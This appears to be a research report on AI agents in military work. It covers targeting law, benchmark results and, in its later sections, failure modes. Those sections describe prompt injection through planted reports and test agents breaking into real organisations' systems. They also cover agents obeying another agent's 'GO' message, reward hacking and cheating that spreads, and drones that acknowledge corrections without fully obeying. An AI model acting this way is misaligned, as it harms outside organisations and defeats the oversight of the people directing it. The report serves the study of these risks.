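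Limits are harder to write when the same action can be trivial or disastrous. In the force allocation scenario, an agent might move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It might also move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before it starts, and leave the attackers exposed. In the software, both are reassignments of one unit, so an agent with the tools to make the first can make the second. A rule that the agent "may reassign units" would allow both. The limit has to depend on what the unit is doing and what would happen without it.

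Richard and colleagues point out that when the coordination agent reorders its priorities, the change looks the same whether new intelligence prompted it or the agent has misread the commander's intent. An officer could ask the agent for its reason, but a language model's explanation may not match what caused its output. A better check is to rerun the case without the new intelligence. If the priorities still change, something else caused it.

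### Coordination and handover

On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that all six crew members ejected and survived, but gave no cause because the investigation was still under way. Whatever the cause, the incident shows why a coalition agent would have to pass an ally's aircraft positions to everyone who might shoot at the aircraft, in time for them to hold fire, without revealing what the ally keeps secret.

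An agent would also have to keep track of which country's rules apply, since one country may permit a strike that another forbids. If the coordinating agent merges the two countries' reports into a single recommendation, it has to preserve that difference, because the officer who receives the recommendation may be bound by the stricter rule.

Agents must also hand their work over to people. In the maritime scenario, they do this at every change of watch. The relieving officer inherits an up-to-date picture in which the agent has mixed sensor observations with its own inferences. Suppose the agent labelled a slow-moving contact as a fishing boat at 2 a.m. only because of its speed. At 6 a.m. the new officer sees "fishing boat" and has no reason to doubt it. Having the same picture on every watch has improved shared awareness, but the officer can't tell how far to trust it.

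A usable handover would separate observations from guesses, list what the agent is doing, and show which actions a person can still cancel. One way to check is to ask the relieving officers, ten minutes into the watch, which contacts nobody has identified. The same standard applies to emergencies. An officer who takes over a partly executed plan when the network fails needs to know which steps are done.

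### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

When an operation involves force, an agent's work must also comply with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes these rules and is campaigning for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines three of the rules in detail. Following each one requires both recognising facts and making value judgements.

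Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. To apply this test to a warship, an agent would mainly have to recognise it as a warship. The ICRC accepts that a weapon responding to the signature of a particular type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake.

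A truck is much harder to judge as a target. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a lawful target only while it is carrying them. A similar truck may be carrying families away from the fighting. A camera that identifies trucks perfectly would not distinguish the two, because the difference is in how people are using them.

Judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked is even harder. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. The ICRC also gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one acting to help the enemy loses it for as long as the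 theft lasts, even though their movements could be identical.

Most of these questions have factual answers, even if the facts are hidden, so researchers can partly score how well an agent applies distinction. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often language models choose to strike purely civilian targets in simulated conflicts, and treats any result above zero as a red line. It separately counts strikes on dual-use targets, such as a power station that supplies both a base and a town, as a grey zone. Attacking such a target may be lawful, but only after a careful assessment. Both measures require researchers to classify the targets in advance, which is the difficult part in a real war.

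Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate the harm, including indirect effects such as a hospital losing power. The advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the wider plan. Destroying one radar may achieve little alone but a great deal as part of an attack on a whole air defence system.

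Whether the harm is excessive is a value judgement. An agent might correctly predict that a strike on a radar would kill four civilians, but no sensor can measure whether destroying the radar justifies those deaths. A commander could set a limit beforehand, such as no expected civilian deaths, and software could enforce it, but the commander would then be judging without knowing the particular case. If software set its own limit, it would be making the judgement itself, and the ICRC holds that only people may do that.

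The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, when several targets would bring a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

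Machines could do some of this well. An agent can keep checking a target until the last second without tiring. But it needs current information to check against, and the maps of Minab were out of date. Deciding what is "feasible" also takes judgement, because the word means what is practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would have let a person prevent civilian harm, the law may require the slower one.

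### How the tasks differ

These demands vary greatly between kinds of work. The legal demands depend more on an operation's effects than on the type of machine. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* counts cyber operations and decision support as military AI and applies the same three rules to any use of force. A staff agent that ranks targets therefore needs far more legal judgement than one that drafts a leave roster.

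Commanders partly choose how much time is available. A crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but a planned strike on a building can often wait. Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had shortened targeting timelines in the war with Iran. Commanders could have used some of the time saved for checking.

Feedback matters because people and agents can correct only the mistakes they find out about. When a vehicle hits a wall, the mistake is clear at once. A campaign's outcome is a less reliable sign of how good the plan was, since a poor plan may succeed through luck and a good one may fail because the enemy was better. The table gives typical conditions for each kind of work.

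| Task | Time available | Reversibility | Quality of feedback | Legal judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work | Minutes to days | High until someone acts on the document | Quick for routine paperwork; slow and ambiguous for plans | Little for administration; a great deal for target lists and strike plans |
| Cyber operations | Seconds or less in defence; often weeks to prepare an attack | Mixed: an operator can reconnect a blocked device, but can't easily recall software that has spread | Fast on the immediate technical effect; poor on damage to connected systems | Moderate; high if civilian services could fail |
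| Uncrewed vehicles | Seconds to avoid an obstacle; minutes or hours to choose a route | A vehicle can turn back, but a collision is permanent | Good while sensors and navigation work; poor under jamming or spoofing | Little for unarmed transport, apart from the safety of people nearby; high if the vehicle carries weapons |
| Use of force | Seconds against a missile; hours or days for many planned strikes | None for deaths; little for destruction | Often late and incomplete, especially about civilian harm | Highest: distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack |

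## How capable and reliable are current agents at these tasks?

AI agents do best at tasks where they can quickly tell whether each step has worked. In a test published in December 2026, agents took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Two months earlier, the best of twenty language models got only 62 per cent of the points that experts look for in a military planning brief. There is much less public evidence on how agents would perform in war, where an enemy fights back and a unit may have only the computers it carries.

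### Cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

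OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's ranges before.

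The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work. Because an armed force is unlikely to want an attack agent that refuses such work, the result is a reasonable guide to what an armed force could do with these models, but a poor guide to what the public can do with them.

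The lack of defenders probably matters most. If defenders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the intruder each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice only about 20 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5.3 hours, would escape notice about 57 per cent of the time.

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

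Even the newest models fail at many harder problems. GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, but it did much worse when the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test it on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Agents also tend to lose information between the stages of an attack. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies of penetration testing, in which testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. The agents lost track of passwords they had found, connections they had opened and routes they had discovered. Most of the studies predate the newest models, which may have less trouble with this.

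Testing whether an agent can break into a network covers only part of what a military operation requires. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its cyber range tests whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a company network. The range doesn't test whether the model would leave a hospital's computers alone on the way to a military target. An agent's ability to attack a network also doesn't show that it can defend one, which requires stopping intruders without cutting off the people who need the network.

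### Staff work

The US Air Force has published the most detailed comparisons between military staff and planning software. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, companies build tools in about two weeks, and battle managers then try them in a simulated operation. Most of the tools only help people make specific decisions, so the results show how well software does parts of an agent's job.

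DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a known target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than a commander could read.

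Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day when clouds would block the sensor's view of the target. Henley reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Such an error is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but until then it can make many options invalid.

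In DASH 3, later in 2025, people and software had to produce whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and risk. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that judges considered 97 per cent of the best tool's options workable, but only 48 per cent of the people's. These figures compare the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. One operator described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good start that still needed work.

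The organisers of DASH 3 saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. However, the simulation could not fully represent weather, the kind of detail the software had overlooked in DASH 2. The organisers therefore added events such as airfield closures by hand.

In May 2026 a larger experiment called MASH linked three tools from different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools they could do five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data. *DAF Advances AI,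 C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a further round in September but gives no figures for speed or quality, so the series' best public figures on quality are a year old.

### Working out what the problem is

The DASH software started with a well-defined problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage, mission analysis, in which a staff reads everything available and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI. Weak results are awkward for its military business, but they also help sell its training data and testing services.

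Each of the ten scenarios included ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis, including orders, intelligence reports and legal guidance. Some were incomplete or contradictory. A model had to turn them into a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items that experts had written in advance.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of models included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those a planner would have to infer. Models were good at restating the limits on an operation (72 per cent) but poor at working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31 per cent).

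At least 60 per cent of the missed points were plain omissions. In one set of documents, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer would find nothing false in that brief, but could not plan from it without knowing which governments had agreed to help.

The briefs also contained outright mistakes. A typical one was treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, with an average of 3.1 per brief, 1.4 of them critical. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another, so a staff that relied on it could lose its planning tool during a crisis.

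It's hard to say how bad 62 per cent is, because the researchers had no human briefs for comparison, which take a planning team a week or more to write. Four trained planners who graded a sample also agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the results suggest software is much better at finding ways to solve a stated problem than at working out which problem the commander has.

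Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high changed scores by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and did not always improve them. Dividing the work among several agents may help more. *IFPV* (2026) splits planning among four agents, one of which checks the plan. In simulation, this raised mission success by 19.4 per cent compared with a language model that planned in a single step. Checking a plan is easier in a simulation, though, because somebody has already defined success.

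### Aircraft and drones

Software can fly a fighter aircraft well in a limited task. In a 2020 simulation run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in close combat. The software received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, some of which included dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights, but DARPA did not disclose who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software during the tests, so the 21 flights don't measure the reliability of a single version of the software. Helsing's Centaur, which flew the Gripen, has a shorter public record of three announced flights.

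These AI pilots learned one task through repeated practice with a clear score. Their success is weak evidence about whether a language model could plan the aircraft's mission. An AI pilot's skill is also useless if the crew won't rely on it. The War Zone reports that in an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants, one pilot switched off the software because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Self-guiding drones have worked well in combat, though nobody has published a controlled trial. If Kateryna Bondar's estimates of hit rates are right, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones for each hit with autonomous navigation and nearly seven without it. These figures use the midpoints of her ranges, which are 75 per cent with autonomous navigation and 15 per cent without. But the two rates may not be directly comparable, because conditions vary between units and crews may save their best drones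 for easier or more valuable targets.

The hit rate also doesn't measure the drone's judgement, since a person usually chooses the target. A force using drones that find their own targets would need to know how often they pick the wrong one. Public accounts of Russia's V2U drone give no reliable figure for this.

### General agent work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a civilian benchmark, in October 2025. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, a large gain in about a year, but the agent's work still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

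ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Frontier models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. That 30-point gap comes from the software around the model, so a force that tests a model in one setup and fields it in another may find that it performs very differently.

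The results on both benchmarks are encouraging for military tasks that no one has rehearsed, but neither benchmark includes an opponent trying to mislead the agent, and mistakes on them can't kill anyone.

### Consistency

A benchmark score is usually an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent will succeed tomorrow at a task it completed today. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

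The researchers measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly predictable. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The researchers average this score over all the tasks.

Consistency was low across the models, even though the newer ones were much more accurate. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Most models handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording that kept the same meaning. That would be a serious weakness in a headquarters, where two officers may phrase the same order differently.

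Newer models state confidence levels that are closer to their average accuracy, but on GAIA those levels have not become better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an officer can't use that number to decide which answers to check.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the two that beat Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its long runs, which suggests that it is more consistent, at least in cyber attack.

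The same degree of inconsistency is much easier to tolerate in an attack on a network than in supply or the use of force, because the attack needs to succeed only once, while the other operations need every attempt to work. An agent that breaks into a network in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts, as long as nobody notices the failures. If an agent picks a safe route for 90 per cent of convoys, the chance that ten convoys all get a safe route is only 35 per cent.

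### Why long tasks are hard

An agent that rarely gets any single step wrong can also fail because a task has many steps. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, an agent has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps and a 37 per cent chance of completing 100. At 99.9 per cent per step, its chance of completing 100 is about 90 per cent.

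The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate per step from the overall success rate. An agent that completes the 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts performs as if each step had a 96.3 per cent chance of success. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 10, the figure is 98.4 per cent. Here, an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the overall success rate, which helps explain how agents can go from nearly useless to useful within a few months.

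But the formula assumes that a single error ruins the task, and agents can often recover. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong but corrects nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent.

Agents need feedback to recover from mistakes. An agent usually finds out at once when its attack on a network fails and can try another route, but it gets no error message when it leaves an ally out of a planning brief. This is probably one reason agents have advanced further in hacking than in mission analysis.

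The steps are not independent either. One out-of-date note about a flooded road can spoil every later step that uses it, while a run that starts with correct information may go well throughout. Richard and colleagues add that each output in a chain becomes the next input, which changes what repeated trials can show. Testers can't predict the success rate of a hundred-step mission by measuring the rate for single steps and raising it to the hundredth power.

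Cross-checking is also weaker when agents share errors. If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three use the same model and the same false note, they may well be wrong together, and the majority can be wrong nearly 10 per cent of the time. A second sensor or a person who knows the road would be a better check than two more copies of the agent.

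### What a unit can carry

When jamming cuts a unit off from data centres, the first limit on which models it can run is the memory of its own computers. They have to store all of a model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Models are commonly compressed so that each parameter takes up half a byte. At that size, a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes, which requires a server with several large processors, plus power and cooling.

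Speed is another limit. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a computer running an ordinary model has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A small computer in a vehicle might read 200 gigabytes per second, so a 15.5-gigabyte model would produce about 13 tokens per second. If the agent needs 1,000 tokens for each step, a step takes well over a minute and a hundred steps take more than two hours. Data centre processors can read memory more than ten times as fast. Some newer models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but the computer in the vehicle still has to store all of them.

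Smaller models usually perform worse, though the gap varies. On MA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.12 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.05, while two Gemini models tied. GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download and run, scored 0.505, against 0.574 for the best model overall. A headquarters with its own servers could therefore keep most of the planning skill if it lost its outside connection, but a truck or a foot patrol would lose more because it would have to run a smaller model.

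Losing a connection affects narrow tools less. Software that tracks a target in video can run on a small board inside a drone, as it already has in Ukraine. The Zero Energy result is much harder to reproduce without a connection, because the agents relied on very large models for many hours. An attack agent on an isolated network, as the US Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE, would have to bring a much smaller model or find enough computing power on the machines it entered.

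### Skill, reliability and evidence

Running the same case several times helps distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of reliability. An agent that fails every time probably lacks the skill, the information or the right tool, while one that sometimes succeeds has the skill but doesn't use it reliably.

Agents can gain missing skills quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, but the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, beat it in every completed run. Mission analysis may improve as fast, but for now agents still miss inferences, which is a good reason not to let one define a commander's problem on its own. Reliability has improved more slowly. A force can partly compensate with independent checks if it leaves time for them and the errors are visible.

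For many military tasks, the larger gap is in the evidence of how well agents perform. Armed forces have published very little on how well agents can maintain an accurate picture of activity at sea when an enemy is trying to deceive them, coordinate allies that follow different rules, or hand over a half-finished operation. An agent might already do some of these tasks well, but a commander would have little basis for relying on it.

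Even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty when there are few runs. Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate under those conditions is above about 78 per cent. AISI would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 99 per cent. At $168 each, those runs would cost around $50,000 in model use, which is cheap for a military test. But an armed force can't fight the same campaign 300 times, and simulated campaigns are a substitute only to the extent that they resemble the real war.

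## How do agents fail when they are deceived, pressed or working in groups?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the computers of real organisations. The agents were skilled enough to do this, but they misjudged what they were allowed to attack, and tests of skill don't measure that judgement.

A capable agent can do serious damage if an enemy feeds it false information, if it can't finish its task by permitted means, or if it copies another agent's rule-breaking. Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises also threaten nuclear strikes and carry them out, though how often depends heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. None of this evidence comes from a war. The July incidents come closest to a real operation because the agents entered real systems.

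### Planted text and false readings

An agent's language model receives its orders and the material it looks up as a single stream of text. Labels mark which words come from the officer and which from a retrieved document, and developers train models to follow only the officer's orders. But training doesn't guarantee that they will, and an attacker may be able to overcome it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries it out.

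Suppose the logistics agent checks local road reports before it routes the water trucks. A false report of a closed bridge could mislead a human officer as easily as the agent. If the report also contained an instruction to send all trucks onto the coast road, the officer would ignore it, because orders don't come through road reports. The agent might follow the instruction and, if it can send movement orders, send the trucks there.

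Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, points out that the commander's order remains authentic in such an attack, because the enemy has changed only how the agent interprets it. Checking the order for forgery would not detect the attack. An armed force could lower the risk for an office agent by letting it read only trusted documents, but an intelligence agent has to read intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts, many of which the enemy wrote.

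An agent may also accept an instruction from another agent that has no authority to give one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents hesitated before running unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, having noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. No enemy was involved, but one with access to post on that board could have sent the same message.

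False sensor data changes an agent's picture of the situation without giving it any instruction, so it makes sensible plans for a situation that doesn't exist. Sahoo imagines eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes the enemy feeds in false data suggesting a valuable target nearby, and three drones accept it. The commander tells them to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. It has gathered more of the false readings than the others, so its new plan still gives the target a lot of weight.

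Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers, so they don't show how often this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent that receives a correction makes a new plan, which can take account of the correction without changing much. The commander would see an acknowledgement on the screen and would have to check where the drone's camera was pointing to learn that the drone had not fully obeyed.

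### Tasks that agents can't finish by permitted means

An agent is under a kind of pressure when it can't reach its goal within the rules, even though it doesn't get tired or frightened. Developers train agents by rewarding success, but this can also reward cheating if an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has learned to look for such flaws may keep doing so even when its instructions forbid it.

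The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness to obtain a secret code. It included 198 tasks (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Some found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software service and to reach the internet through it. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones. They began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

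Much of the attack did nothing to raise the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had their codes, which they had obtained by a shortcut. They carried out further break-ins because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the codes, but OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

Some agents also showed goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned objective during a long task. They started collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, whether or not their own tasks needed them. One noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Other agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Richard and colleagues warn that a military agent's objectives may also shift under operational pressure. Drift is hard to notice from outside because the agent stays busy and each step follows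 from the one before.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The agents were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so they could get online without breaking out of anything. The instructions also didn't list which systems were off limits.

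Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the setup, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model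 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model's decision to stop also looked more like luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming significantly less likely to proceed when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

The company then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems might be lower.

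These rates are far higher than the rate of actual incidents. The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In August Anthropic found a seventh, in transcripts that the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But most of those runs probably gave the agent no route to a real target. The 80 and 30 per cent figures apply when an agent has a task with no permitted solution, conflicting signs about what is real and a way to do harm. A cyber unit in a war could often meet similar conditions, because its agents would face targets they can't reach and networks that soldiers and civilians share.

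Both companies had switched off safeguards that their public products use. OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it added the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. A military that wants an agent to attack networks would also have to remove some of those safeguards. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, which the US Army wants to operate on networks where nobody can contact it, would behave than of how an agent that drafts reports would.

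The problem also appeared outside those two sets of tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that both companies' models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AISI.

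### Cheating that spreads

The agents on OpenAI's message board picked up methods and goals from one another, but an incident can't show how much of their behaviour came from copying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

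When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program marked as accepted, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest programs. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for about four-fifths of the agents. The table shows how often three models cheated as the number of accepted cheating programs in the record increased.

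| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A force could therefore greatly reduce the problem by choosing the right model, but one experiment isn't enough to base that choice on. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues found that an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

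Agents seem to copy cheats partly because they take the record as permission. With no example to follow, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were given one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases. A teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

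Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't mark any work as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

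Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted in the record.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

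A military version might start with a routine fuel report. Suppose a headquarters' software rejects any report with a blank field, and one unit's agent fills the gap with yesterday's figure. Other agents see that the software accepts the report and do the same, so the commander gets a complete set of reports, many of them out of date. Comparing the reports with one another wouldn't reveal the shared error.

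That example is an extrapolation. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But even without a planted cheat, a third of agents cheated in the first round in teams that started with an empty record and knew how acceptance worked.

People copy rule-breaking too, and Vaid drew on research into how they do it when making the predictions. Armed forces already deal with units that copy one another's shortcuts, but hundreds of copies of one model may share the same weakness, and a bad example can reach all of them before anyone reads the record.

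### Escalation in simulated crises

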